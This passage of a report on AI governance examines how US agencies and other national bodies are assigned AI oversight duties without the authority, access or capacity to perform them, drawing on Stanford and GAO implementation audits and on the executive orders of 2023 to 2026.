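# AI Oversight Duties Given to Bodies That Cannot Carry Them Out

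## What does it mean for a body to be unable to carry out an oversight duty?

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) largely by giving tasks to named bodies. A state legislature may tell its civil rights agency to police hiring software. A president may tell an intelligence agency to measure how well new models can break into computers. The European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk, divides enforcement between the European Commission and authorities in the member countries. An *oversight duty* is a task of this kind, in which a law, order or agreement assigns a body to check AI systems, test them, set rules for them or enforce those rules.

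Lawmakers can create an oversight duty in a sentence, but equipping a body to perform it takes more time and money, and sometimes a body has the duty without the means. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out that a statute can set out duties in detail while the institution responsible for them has too few staff or too little power.

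In this report, a *mismatch* exists when lawmakers or officials assign an oversight duty to a body that lacks the authority, access or capacity to perform it. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) use "regulatory mismatch" differently, for a rule poorly suited to the harm it targets. They doubt, for instance, that restricting language models is the best way to prevent bioweapons, since laboratories and raw materials may be easier to control. An agency could be fully able to enforce such a rule, so the rule would not necessarily involve a mismatch in the sense used here.

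### Authority, access and capacity

A body needs enough authority, access and capacity to carry out an oversight duty. *Authority* is the legal power to demand information, set binding rules or impose penalties. *Access* is the practical ability to examine an AI system, its data and its records, and to talk to the people who run it. *Capacity* is the staff, skills, money and time that the duty needs.

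Suppose a US state passes a law requiring its Consumer Protection Office to test every AI hiring tool on sale in the state for racial and sex bias once a year. The office has authority, because it can demand documents and fine vendors. It also has access, because vendors must give it a working copy of each tool and a sample of its past decisions, and they comply. But it lacks capacity. There are 140 tools on the market, a competent test takes one analyst six weeks, and the office has two investigators, neither of whom knows any statistics. Testing every tool would take 840 analyst-weeks a year, and two people can supply about 90. Bigger fines would not help; the office needs about nineteen analysts. If the state hired them and the vendors then moved their tools onto private servers and sent only summaries, the office would still be unable to test the tools, because it would have lost access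 to them.

A body usually gets to see records through a legal power to demand them, but it can also have access without that authority. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks officials to design a voluntary framework for the models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Developers who join can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The same section states that it does not authorize a mandatory licence. Officials may therefore see a great deal, but only for as long as the developers agree. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's in-house research arm, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to join.

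A body can have enough staff and still lack the capacity to carry out an oversight duty. Guha and colleagues argue that rules requiring companies to disclose facts about their models work only if the agency has the technical expertise to know which facts matter and to verify them, even though such rules look cheap to run. Prabhakar and colleagues group mandate, authority, staff, expertise and stable funding under "institutional capacity", and ask separately whether reviewers have enough independence and access. That grouping is reasonable for scoring a country's policies on paper, but it helps to treat authority separately when working out why a particular duty failed, because the remedies differ. An agency can gain expertise by hiring a statistician, but hiring won't give it the power to issue subpoenas.

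Some duties are impossible for any body to carry out. Guha and colleagues distinguish institutional feasibility from technical feasibility, and they illustrate the latter with watermarking, which hides a signal in AI output so that others can recognise it. Experts heavily dispute whether anyone can do this reliably for text. If no method exists, moving the duty to a richer agency won't help, because the problem is the duty itself rather than the choice of body. The two kinds of feasibility are hard to separate in practice, since a well-staffed agency might develop a missing method that a weak one never will.

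### Statutes and executive orders

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so much of the federal effort relies on presidential policy and the powers agencies already have. The limits on what a president can assign to an agency are therefore important.

Congress can pass a statute that creates a new power, attaches penalties to it and funds the people who will use it. An executive order, which is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, has a narrower reach. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal force only where it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Few domestic orders rest on the Constitution alone. When President Trump directed the Secretary of Agriculture in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running through the COVID-19 pandemic, he relied on the Defense Production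 Act, which lets presidents allocate materials for national defense. President Harry Truman had no such statute to rely on when he ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court held his order unconstitutional.

*Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, another Congressional Research Service report, concludes from Supreme Court cases that executive officials also may not compel payments from the Treasury without an appropriation from Congress.

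Presidents therefore write these limits into their orders. Agencies are to carry out Executive Order 14409 "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations", and such wording is routine. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, explained the effect of the legal limit in *Building and Construction Trades Department, AFL-CIO v. Allbaugh* (2002), a case about a George W. Bush order on labor agreements in federally funded construction. That order applied "to the extent permitted by law". The court held that an agency must carry out the order if it lawfully can, but must follow its statute if the statute forbids that, which is also what the president has told it to do. The court added that if Truman had told his Secretary of Commerce to secure steel only to the extent the law allowed, the 1952 steel seizure case would have been a rather mundane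 dispute about the secretary's statutory powers.

An order can thus give an agency a new task without adding to its powers or budget. How much this matters depends on what the agency already had. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could already issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, so the instruction in Executive Order 14409 to issue more of them needed no new law. The Treasury was in a weaker position. The order gave it 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair, but the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the department would pay for this, or what resources the agencies had for technical work such as designing tests of AI models. The Service wrote its briefing five weeks after the order was signed, so the briefing identifies a risk that agencies would lack the means to do their new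 tasks but cannot show that this happened.

Outsiders have little recourse when an agency ignores an order. Under another stock clause, Executive Order 14409 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. When a statute imposes a clear duty, people harmed by the agency's inaction can ask a court for a writ of mandamus, which compels officials to act. Orders are also easier to undo than statutes. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave agencies a long list of AI tasks in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Congress sometimes strengthens an order by ratifying it. Richards describes a petroleum reserve that President Warren Harding created in Alaska by order in 1923, though his authority to include the submerged land within it was doubtful. The Supreme Court later held that Congress had ratified the order in the act that made Alaska a state.

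### When is an assignment fair?

Whether a body can perform a duty is a question of fact, but whether anyone should have given it the duty is a question of fairness. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), a paper by computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers, offers a useful framework for the second question from outside public administration. It starts from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's point that "responsible" has several senses. A person can be responsible as the cause of an event, as someone liable in law, or as someone who deserves blame. A person can also have responsibilities, the tasks and duties that come with a role, and an oversight duty is of this last kind.

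For these role-responsibilities they propose four criteria:

- The duty should be clearly stated.
- It should be appropriate to the context, with effort in proportion to the need.
- The actor should be able to achieve it with the capabilities and support available.
- It should not conflict with the actor's other tasks or duties.

Two examples come from engineering. It is unrealistic to expect a human to take over instantly from a self-driving car, so a duty to do so is not achievable. An engineer whose delivery date leaves no time to make the product acceptably safe has a duty to deliver on time that conflicts with the duty to make the product safe.

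Porter and colleagues count regulators among the institutions that can bear responsibilities, but they leave public law, the law that governs public bodies, out of their analysis of legal liability. Applying the criteria to agencies therefore extends their work, but the criteria mostly fit. Two tasks in Executive Order 14409 differ in clarity. Anyone can check whether the Treasury has formed a clearinghouse within 30 days. The Committee on National Security Systems had the same 30 days to "prioritize" the defense of certain government networks by taking "appropriate and expeditious action", and it is hard to say what would count as failing to do so. A law fails on context if it makes the invented Consumer Protection Office spend six weeks on a résumé spell-checker, just as it does on software that rejects applicants, because this wastes effort however many analysts the office has. The office's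 duties would conflict if the law also required it to publish all its results while an older statute forbade it to reveal vendors' trade secrets.

Whether a duty is achievable depends on the body's authority, access and capacity, and also on its "available support", because a body may rely on work that others have not finished. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the EU AI Act needs completed technical standards as well as adequate institutions to operate. A national authority could have all the inspectors it needs and still lack a standard to inspect against.

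Under public law, an agency cannot decline a statute, whereas an engineer with an impossible brief can object, renegotiate or resign. If Congress funds only part of the work, the courts expect the agency to carry out as much of the scheme as the money allows. An assignment can therefore fail every one of the criteria and still be binding. The criteria are best used to judge the lawmakers' choice, and they do not excuse an agency for doing nothing.

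Porter and colleagues discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to an accident takes the blame for decisions that others made much earlier. A small office that fails to meet an unachievable duty could be blamed in the same way, especially when contractors and suppliers share the work and it is hard to tell who was meant to do what.

### Late, unwilling or redirected

A body that has not performed a duty may still be able to perform it. It may be late or refusing to act, or its leaders may have turned to other priorities. A count of missed deadlines does not separate these cases from inability.

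A dispute over nuclear waste shows how American judges have separated inability from refusal. A 1983 statute required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on a licence for a waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, within three years of an application, or four if it explained the delay in writing. The application came in June 2008, but the Commission later shut down its review while it still had at least $11.1 million to spend on it. In *In re Aiken County* (2013), the D.C. Circuit ordered the Commission to resume, with Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissenting. The majority accepted that an agency cannot proceed when Congress appropriates nothing. But it did not excuse the Commission on the grounds that Congress had yet to provide the full cost, probably never would, or had signalled a wish to stop through low recent appropriations. Nor could the Commission stop because it disliked the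 policy.

The ruling settles when an agency is breaking the law, which is slightly different from whether it can do the job. An agency with a sum like $11.1 million may be legally required to continue work that it has far too little money to finish, so it can be in breach of a duty that it also lacks the means to carry out.

Auditors make a similar distinction. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, keeps a *High Risk List* of government programmes at high risk of waste or failure. GAO rates leadership commitment separately from capacity, which it defines as people and resources, so an agency can score well on one and badly on the other. GAO's *Heightened Attention Could Save Billions More and Improve Government Efficiency and Effectiveness* (2025) gives an example of good evidence on capacity, because it compares what the work required with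 what an agency had instead of only asserting that resources were short. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) began fiscal year 2022 with about 35 percent fewer staff than its own target, and had 9 percent of its disaster-response workforce available for Hurricane Milton in 2024.

For an AI duty, the evidence to look for is roughly this:

| Explanation | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
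| Mismatch | The statute grants no relevant power; developers have turned down requests for access; posts stand empty against a staffing target; the body asked for the missing means and did not get them |
| Delay by a capable body | Drafts or partial results exist; the body has given a reason and a new date; it finishes later with the same powers and staff |
| Refusal | Money sits unspent and qualified staff are idle; work stops without any loss of means; officials object to the policy itself |
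| Changed priorities | A new president or agency head revokes the order, rewrites the mission, moves staff elsewhere or asks for a smaller budget |

Changed priorities are the hardest to distinguish from mismatch because they can cause it. If a new agency head dislikes an AI testing programme and lets its engineers leave, the office will be unable to test anything two years later. Who cut the staff, when, and whether anyone asked for replacements therefore matter more than the office's final state. Even GAO attributes FEMA's limits partly to how the agency managed its workforce. The Treasury's failure to seek clearinghouse money for fiscal year 2027 is weak evidence of indifference, because departments normally prepare their requests many months ahead and the order came only in June 2026. Leaving the money out of the following year's request would be stronger evidence.

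If a president revokes the order that created a duty, the duty ends, so no body can fail to carry it out. A duty created by statute remains even if the president no longer wants it carried out, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned.

Enforcement duties raise a further difficulty because inaction may be a lawful choice. In a part of the *Aiken County* opinion that no other judge joined, Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a president may decline to prosecute violators of a federal law, even out of disagreement with the law. An agency that brings no cases under an AI rule may therefore be using its lawful discretion, or it may have no one who can build a case, and outsiders cannot tell which. Its internal records are more informative if they show how many complaints came in, how many inquiries it opened, and whether those inquiries stalled for lack of data and engineers or ended because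 an official decided to drop them.

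## How often do AI laws and orders assign duties that go unperformed?

No published study appears to have directly counted how often AI laws and orders assign oversight duties to bodies that cannot carry them out. A direct count would involve listing the oversight duties in a large collection of AI laws and orders, identifying the body responsible for each, and checking whether that body had the authority, access and capacity to do the work. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policy documents, would be a natural place to start, but no analysis of it appears to record who must enforce or monitor each provision.

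The available evidence is indirect. Researchers and auditors have checked whether US agencies produced the documents that laws and orders required, and one team has recorded the legal powers of AI bodies in twenty jurisdictions. But an agency may miss a deadline despite having ample means, or file an empty form on time, and a body with strong legal powers may have no staff who can use them. Counts of the EU countries that have named their enforcement authorities are similarly limited, because a government can name an authority without funding it.

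### Forty-five requirements from 2019 and 2020

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) is the most thorough US count of unperformed duties, and describes the position in late 2022. It examines two executive orders and a statute, all from Donald Trump's first term. Executive Order 13859 of February 2019 promoted American leadership in AI. Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 set principles for the federal government's own use of AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 called for guidance, workforce planning and a centre of expertise to support that use.

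The three researchers searched each text for instructions such as "shall publish" and identified 45 requirements, excluding one whose deadline had not yet passed. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had carried out each one. They counted a requirement as implemented if the agency had produced what the text demanded, even if late. If the text demanded no particular product, they accepted strong public signs that the work was under way. They counted a requirement as not implemented if its deadline had passed with no public sign of the result. They classified the rest as unknown, often because nothing obliged the agency to report on its work.

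| | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 |
| Executive Order 13960 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 26 | 7 | 45 |

These figures come from the paper's appendices and differ from those in its main text. The main text gives 11 implemented, 7 not implemented and 26 unknown, which adds up to 44, not 45. The "11" is probably a slip for 12, because the text describes it as roughly 27 percent of the total. A summary table in the main text shows 27 percent not implemented and 16 percent implemented, the reverse of the appendices, apparently because its two outer column headings are swapped. The abstract gives the share verified as implemented as "fewer than 40 percent", which is true of 27 percent but makes the result sound better than it was.

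All seven requirements that agencies were confirmed to have failed had deadlines. Of the other requirements with deadlines, agencies had met seven, some of them late, and the status of twelve was unknown. Among the 19 requirements without a deadline, the researchers confirmed five as implemented and none as failed. This doesn't necessarily mean that agencies did better without deadlines, because an outsider cannot show that an agency has failed to "consider" or "pursue" something when no date has passed and no document is missing.

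The statute had the worst record, although it had more legal force than the orders. Agencies met none of its four deadlines. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, had to issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021, and agencies then had to publish plans for following it by April 2022. OMB did not issue the guidance, so the agencies could not write their plans. The count includes both failures, although only OMB could have done what was required of it at the time.

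Many of the 45 requirements were not oversight duties. Some were to prioritize AI research in agency budgets, and one was to report on cloud computing for researchers. The totals therefore show how well the government followed its AI instructions in general, which may differ from how well it oversees AI systems.

### The missing AI plans

Executive Order 13859 required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans listing the statutes that let them regulate AI applications, the information they collected from companies about AI, and any new rules they were considering. A full set of plans would have shown which agencies believed they had authority over AI, which is much of the information needed to count mismatches between duties and authority.

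The plans were due in May 2021. By November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues could find them for only five of the 41 agencies they thought the order covered. The other 36, or 88 percent, had published nothing that met the requirement. These included the Department of Transportation, which regulates aviation and car safety, and the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security.

The figure of 41 is an estimate. The order left the co-chairs of a White House committee to decide which agencies it covered, but they published no list, and OMB's instructions for the plans did not include one. The researchers asked a member of the committee and received no answer, so they built their own list from Cabinet-level bodies, 19 independent regulators and the US Agency for International Development. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit published that December, found that the White House science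 office had never told agencies which of them had to comply. GAO recommended that it do so, and the office disagreed. The true failure rate could be above or below 88 percent, and some agencies may not have known that they had a duty to perform.

The five published plans varied widely. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that gave it some power over AI, 32 active collections of information and four planned regulatory actions. The Department of Energy's plan, which also counts as published, had "None" in every section. Energy may have had little to report, but Lawrence and colleagues doubted that every agency had made a real effort to identify its powers.

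The Department of Transportation eventually reviewed its powers over AI and sent its plans to OMB in April 2024, according to GAO. This was nearly three years after the deadline and a few months after GAO recommended doing so. That looks more like delay than inability, although GAO's note does not include the reason for the delay or whether the department needed extra staff.

### Inventories of the government's own AI

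Executive Order 13960 required most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they used AI. The first inventories were due in March 2022, and the failure rate that November depends heavily on which agencies are counted. Lawrence and colleagues identified 220 agencies that the order might cover and found no published uses for 168 of them, or 76 percent. But an agency that used no AI might reasonably have published nothing, since neither the order nor the guidance settled whether it had to file a blank inventory. Among agencies with more than 400 employees, the rate was 62 percent. Among 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using or trying out machine learning, 23 had published no inventory, or 47 percent. This last rate is the most informative because these agencies almost certainly had something to declare.

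A published inventory could still leave out important systems. Customs and Border Protection uses facial recognition to match travellers entering and leaving the country, but its parent department's inventory omitted the system. Secrecy is an unlikely reason, since the agency runs a public website about the system. The order defined AI broadly and exempted several kinds of use, so agencies had to decide what to include.

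The Stanford team first released its findings in December 2022. By the time the paper appeared in 2023, at least eight agencies had posted an inventory or a statement about their AI use, including the Departments of Education, the Treasury and Transportation. If publicity was enough to produce these documents within months, the agencies could probably have written them all along. In December 2023, GAO reported that 20 of the 23 large civilian agencies it examined had declared about 1,200 current or planned uses, and that the other three said they had none. But only five of the 20 had given comprehensive information about every use. An auditor who checked only whether the documents existed would therefore find near-complete compliance, even though most agencies fell short on the contents.

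Lawrence and colleagues attribute the poor record mainly to a lack of expertise, committed leadership and staff, made worse by vague instructions. As evidence that the government struggles to recruit specialists, they note that fewer than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020. But they measured what agencies published and did not compare each agency's staff or budget with the work required, so low capacity is their interpretation of the results. They acknowledge that officials may have expected the second order not to last, since Trump signed it after losing the 2020 election, and that agencies may have neglected work that seemed remote from their main jobs. Low capacity is a more convincing explanation for the missing workforce estimates, which required analysis, than for an agency's failure to post a list of software it already ran.

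### Why did Executive Order 14110 score so much better?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) gave agencies more than 100 requirements. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviewed 13 of them and found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 by June 2024.

How GAO chose the 13 requirements explains much of the result. It picked requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, had government-wide implications for managing AI or recruiting AI staff, and had clear deliverables. The White House had to set up a council and a task force. OMB had to convene agencies' chief AI officers and issue guidance. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had to review hiring rules and "consider" allowing appointments outside the normal process. Most of these tasks fell to the White House or to central agencies that already did similar work. None required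 a company to hand over a model or a document, and the order's rule that developers report on their most powerful models was not among the 13.

GAO also counted late work as complete. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, had until January 2024 to issue a framework for deciding which new technologies should get priority in the security review for cloud services. It finished the framework on June 27, and GAO marked the requirement as fully implemented.

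Early deadlines and clear products cannot fully explain the difference. The two older orders had 22 dated requirements whose deadlines had passed by November 2022, and the Stanford team could confirm only seven as implemented. The difference is partly due to method, because GAO could request internal documents and interview agency officials, whereas the Stanford team relied on what agencies had made public. If GAO had examined the older orders the same way, it would presumably have confirmed more of the requirements as implemented. The White House also paid closer attention to the 2023 order.

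A second Stanford study looked at a wider group of agencies and found improvement, with some reservations, according to FedScoop's *Stanford report*, a January 2025 news article. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, commissioned the research. The researchers asked whether agencies had appointed chief AI officers, published plans for complying with OMB's 2024 guidance on AI, and requested money for the work.

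Among the largest agencies, 86 percent had published a compliance plan or a written statement about their AI use by October 2024. The comparable figure for AI plans under the 2019 order was 12 percent, although the two groups of agencies were not identical. Of the large agencies, 94 percent had publicly named a chief AI officer, compared with only 30 percent of all 266 agencies studied.

Of the chief AI officers agencies had named, 89 percent also held another job, such as chief information officer. Officials told the researchers that this was practical given the tight deadlines and small budgets. According to FedScoop, officials at large agencies also saw advantages in a full-time post, because questions from Congress, auditors and journalists could take up so much of a part-time officer's attention. One interviewee thought the council of chief AI officers knew too little about AI. These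 remarks are some of the best available evidence on capacity because they come from the people doing the work, but they are impressions and do not show that any particular duty went unperformed for lack of time.

Budget requests also suggest that agencies are not performing their AI duties, though less clearly. About 65 percent of agencies requested no funding specifically for AI for fiscal year 2025. The rest requested an average of $270,000 for the chief AI officer's office, excluding the Department of Defense, which requested $435 million. A missing request may only reflect timing, as with the Treasury's clearinghouse, or the agency may have planned to use its general technology budget.

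Most of the compliance plans mentioned a body to govern the agency's AI, but only 33 percent described creating safeguards and oversight mechanisms. The researchers warned that fast reporting deadlines could encourage "compliance theater", in which agencies follow the rules formally and achieve little else. GAO's perfect score has the same problem, because an agency fulfills a requirement to convene a council once the council has met, whether or not its members know enough about AI to be useful.

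### Ninety-four requirements and a list of unfinished work

Many duties outlasted Biden's order. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 current requirements that applied across the government or affected all of it, drawn from five statutes, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. For example, agencies must still have a chief AI officer and publish inventories. The count is as of July 2025, so it excludes Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026.

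GAO also listed ten executive branch groups with a role in overseeing AI or advising on it. Most of them coordinate or advise. One office provides administrative support to a committee that is also on the list, and several groups report to the same part of the White House. This arrangement might help agencies share scarce expertise or leave nobody clearly responsible when a task is late. GAO did not judge how well it worked.

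GAO's count of 94 requirements cannot be used as the denominator for a failure rate. GAO did not test whether agencies had complied, and it included only requirements with ongoing or future work, so a task that an agency finished in 2022 would not appear. It also counted the yearly inventory as one requirement, though many agencies must each produce one. OMB is responsible for 15 of the 94 requirements, including guidance that other agencies need before they can start their own tasks. OMB officials declined to meet with GAO for the review, and OMB did not respond to GAO's request for comments on the draft.

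In its December 2023 audit, GAO found that ten of 23 agencies had met all the requirements specific to them, twelve had met some, and one was exempt. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had implemented four of them, according to GAO. In April 2026, GAO's online list still showed the same four as closed and the other 31 as open.

The implied failure rate of almost 90 percent probably overstates the amount of neglected work. The newest notes on the list date from August 2024, so it may miss later progress. An open recommendation can also be partly complete. OMB issued its overdue guidance in March 2024, but GAO kept the recommendation open because agencies still lacked a template for their plans. The personnel agency had estimated the number of federal AI jobs and forecast future numbers, but had not created or updated a job category for them.

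One of the four closed recommendations is just as hard to interpret. GAO had asked OMB to publish a roadmap of its planned AI policies, as Executive Order 13960 required. OMB argued that Executive Order 14110 made the roadmap unnecessary by listing OMB's tasks and their deadlines. GAO agreed that the new order fully met the recommendation, but the president revoked that order six months later.

### The powers of AI bodies in twenty jurisdictions

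These US studies measure what agencies produced. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined what laws and policies say about the bodies involved. Their sample is the European Union and nineteen countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They left out the United States and China because they wanted places that host no developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

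Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched official legal and government sources for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Experts on each jurisdiction checked the results. When a full search found nothing on a subject, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding. For each public body named in the documents, they noted its type, whether it existed before its AI role, and whether it had enforcement powers.

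The documents name 144 bodies, of which only 31 were created for AI. The other 113, nearly four in five, existed before they took on AI work. Of these, 84 have since received a formal AI mandate, while 29 did work that affected AI without one. Most of the 144 are ministries and sectoral regulators, such as financial supervisors, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators.

Giving AI oversight to an older institution does not by itself create a mismatch between duties and capacity, and it may help avoid one in legal powers. Schwab and colleagues found that 48 percent of all the bodies had enforcement powers, compared with only four of the 31 created for AI, which implies that more than half of the older institutions had them. A financial supervisor can already inspect and penalise banks, including over their use of AI. But its authority covers only the firms it supervises, which may not include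 the company that built the model.

The four new bodies with enforcement powers are two in the United Arab Emirates, a Kenyan office that has only been proposed in a bill, and the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission. Many of the others are institutes that test models. Eleven jurisdictions have some kind of evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot order developers to change them.

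Whether this counts as a mismatch depends on what the institute has to do. A body that only tests models and publishes the results needs access to the models, but not the power to fine anyone. The UK institute has that access only as long as developers agree. The lack of enforcement powers makes such bodies vulnerable, but it does not mean they are failing now.

The researchers also identified 127 provisions that prohibit some use, capability or outcome of AI, and 56 percent of them do not mention any way of detecting a breach. Most of the rest rely on the regulated party to monitor itself or do not say who should monitor, and only about eight of the 127 name anyone else. None of the nine dedicated AI regulators, including the European AI Office, has a stated duty to monitor for breaches of a prohibition. The prohibitions may go unenforced, but this is not a mismatch because nobody assigned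 the duty.

Schwab and colleagues say they recorded legal powers but did not examine staff, budgets or technical skill. They also did not observe whether authorities used their powers. The sample is not globally representative and covers only bodies named in the selected documents.

### The range the evidence permits

The 45 US requirements allow a rough range to be estimated for non-performance, but not for mismatch. If agencies carried out all 26 requirements whose status is unknown, the seven confirmed failures would be the only ones, or 16 percent. If agencies carried out none of the 26, there would be 33 failures, or 73 percent.

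GAO's later audit narrows this range slightly. Executive Order 13960 told the personnel agency to list the government's rotational programmes, in which staff move temporarily between posts, and to report on how these could spread AI expertise. In 2022 the Stanford researchers could not tell whether either task was complete. GAO found that the agency made the list only after collecting information in June 2023 and was still finishing the report that December. Two of the 26 were therefore incomplete when the researchers checked, which raises the lower limit to nine requirements, or 20 percent.

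So agencies had left between 20 and 73 percent of these requirements unperformed in November 2022, though they completed some later. The range does not apply to other laws, and the results for Executive Order 14110 suggest that large agencies can do much better on internal management when the White House is paying attention.

No comparable range exists for mismatches, because none of these studies compares a failed duty with the staff, money and powers it needed. The share of failures caused by inability could be small, as the inventories published soon after the Stanford findings suggest, or large, as the chief AI officers' complaints about time and expertise suggest. Mismatches could also outnumber failures, because an agency without the means to do a job properly can still file the required document. There is even less evidence about oversight of AI companies, since few of the 45 requirements,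 and none of the 13 that GAO found had been met, concerned regulating companies.

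## What happened when US presidents ordered agencies to oversee AI developers?

Three executive orders signed between October 2023 and June 2026 gave agencies work that directly concerned AI developers. President Biden's order used a compulsory reporting power that Congress had granted decades earlier. President Trump's order of December 2025 mainly targeted state AI laws and gave part of that job to two regulators whose power to do it is in dispute. Trump's order of June 2026 depended on developers agreeing to take part.

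### Compulsory reports under Executive Order 14110

Biden's order gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies training, or intending to train, very large models. A company had to describe its training plans, its protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) and the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Until Commerce set its own threshold, developers had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

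Biden drew his legal authority from the Defense Production Act, which Trump had used to keep meat plants open. Section 705 lets the president demand information, by subpoena if necessary, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, had long used this power to survey military suppliers.

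Critics objected that Congress had meant section 705 for occasional surveys, not ongoing reports on commercial software. Defenders could point to the section's broad wording, which does not limit the power to weapons makers. No court settled the question while the order was in force.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. A company would tell the bureau if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than fifteen companies, a workload that even a small team could probably manage. It took comments until October 11 but never issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service.

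Commerce had collected some information by then. The White House announced in January 2024 that the department had used the Act to compel developers to report, and BIS later described a pilot survey it ran that year. The government did not publish the answers, and section 705 generally keeps such information confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies replied or whether officials used the replies.

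The assignment was probably reasonable. BIS had a plausible legal power, experience with compulsory surveys and only a few companies to deal with. It could demand test results but had no right under section 705 to run its own tests or stop a release, though this mattered little because its duty was only to collect information. The duty ended because a new president did not want it. The revocation removed the instruction to Commerce but did not repeal the statute behind it. However, BIS took more than ten months to propose the rule, and if it had finished one, the next administration would have needed a new rulemaking to repeal it.

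### Executive Order 14365 and state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that the order does not and could not preempt (override) state laws, but tells federal agencies to take steps that might lead to preemption later. One such step, suing states over their AI laws, is not an oversight duty because it involves no check on any AI system. But the order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to work on federal rules that would apply to developers.

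The Justice Department had the easiest task, which was to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. It did so on January 9, 2026, a day early. The department can already sue states and employs many litigators, but it needs arguments that will win. It will likely argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. Bullock thinks this would probably fail against the best-known laws, because the Supreme Court held in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) that such challenges generally require deliberate discrimination against out-of-state businesses.

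The task force had its first success in a lawsuit that Elon Musk's xAI filed against Colorado on April 9 over the state's law against algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Colorado has since revised the law. Because the state had already agreed to the pause, the case is weak evidence that the department's legal theories would hold up in court if a state contested them.

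The Commerce Department missed two March 11 deadlines, one to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws and the other to issue a notice making states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. WLF found that neither had appeared by June 22. Lack of authority cannot explain the failure to publish the evaluation, because Commerce needed no power over anyone to write it.

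The broadband notice was harder because about $21 billion was at stake and the order let Commerce withhold money only as far as federal law permits. On March 6, the head of the Commerce agency that runs the programme announced a delay to review the many comments and hear from state officials again, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). The agency seems capable of issuing the notice, despite the delay. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) also noted that 90 days was a short time to write novel policies that would stand up in court.

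One adviser's workload may have caused further delays. The order required Commerce, the FCC and the FTC to consult David Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI, and required every agency to consult him about whether to attach conditions to its grants. Bullock doubted that Sacks had enough staff to review all the agencies' responses properly.

### Can a communications regulator set rules for AI models?

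The FCC regulates communications by radio, television, wire, satellite and cable. Executive Order 14365 required its chair to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard would be an important form of oversight, but it is doubtful that the FCC could impose one.

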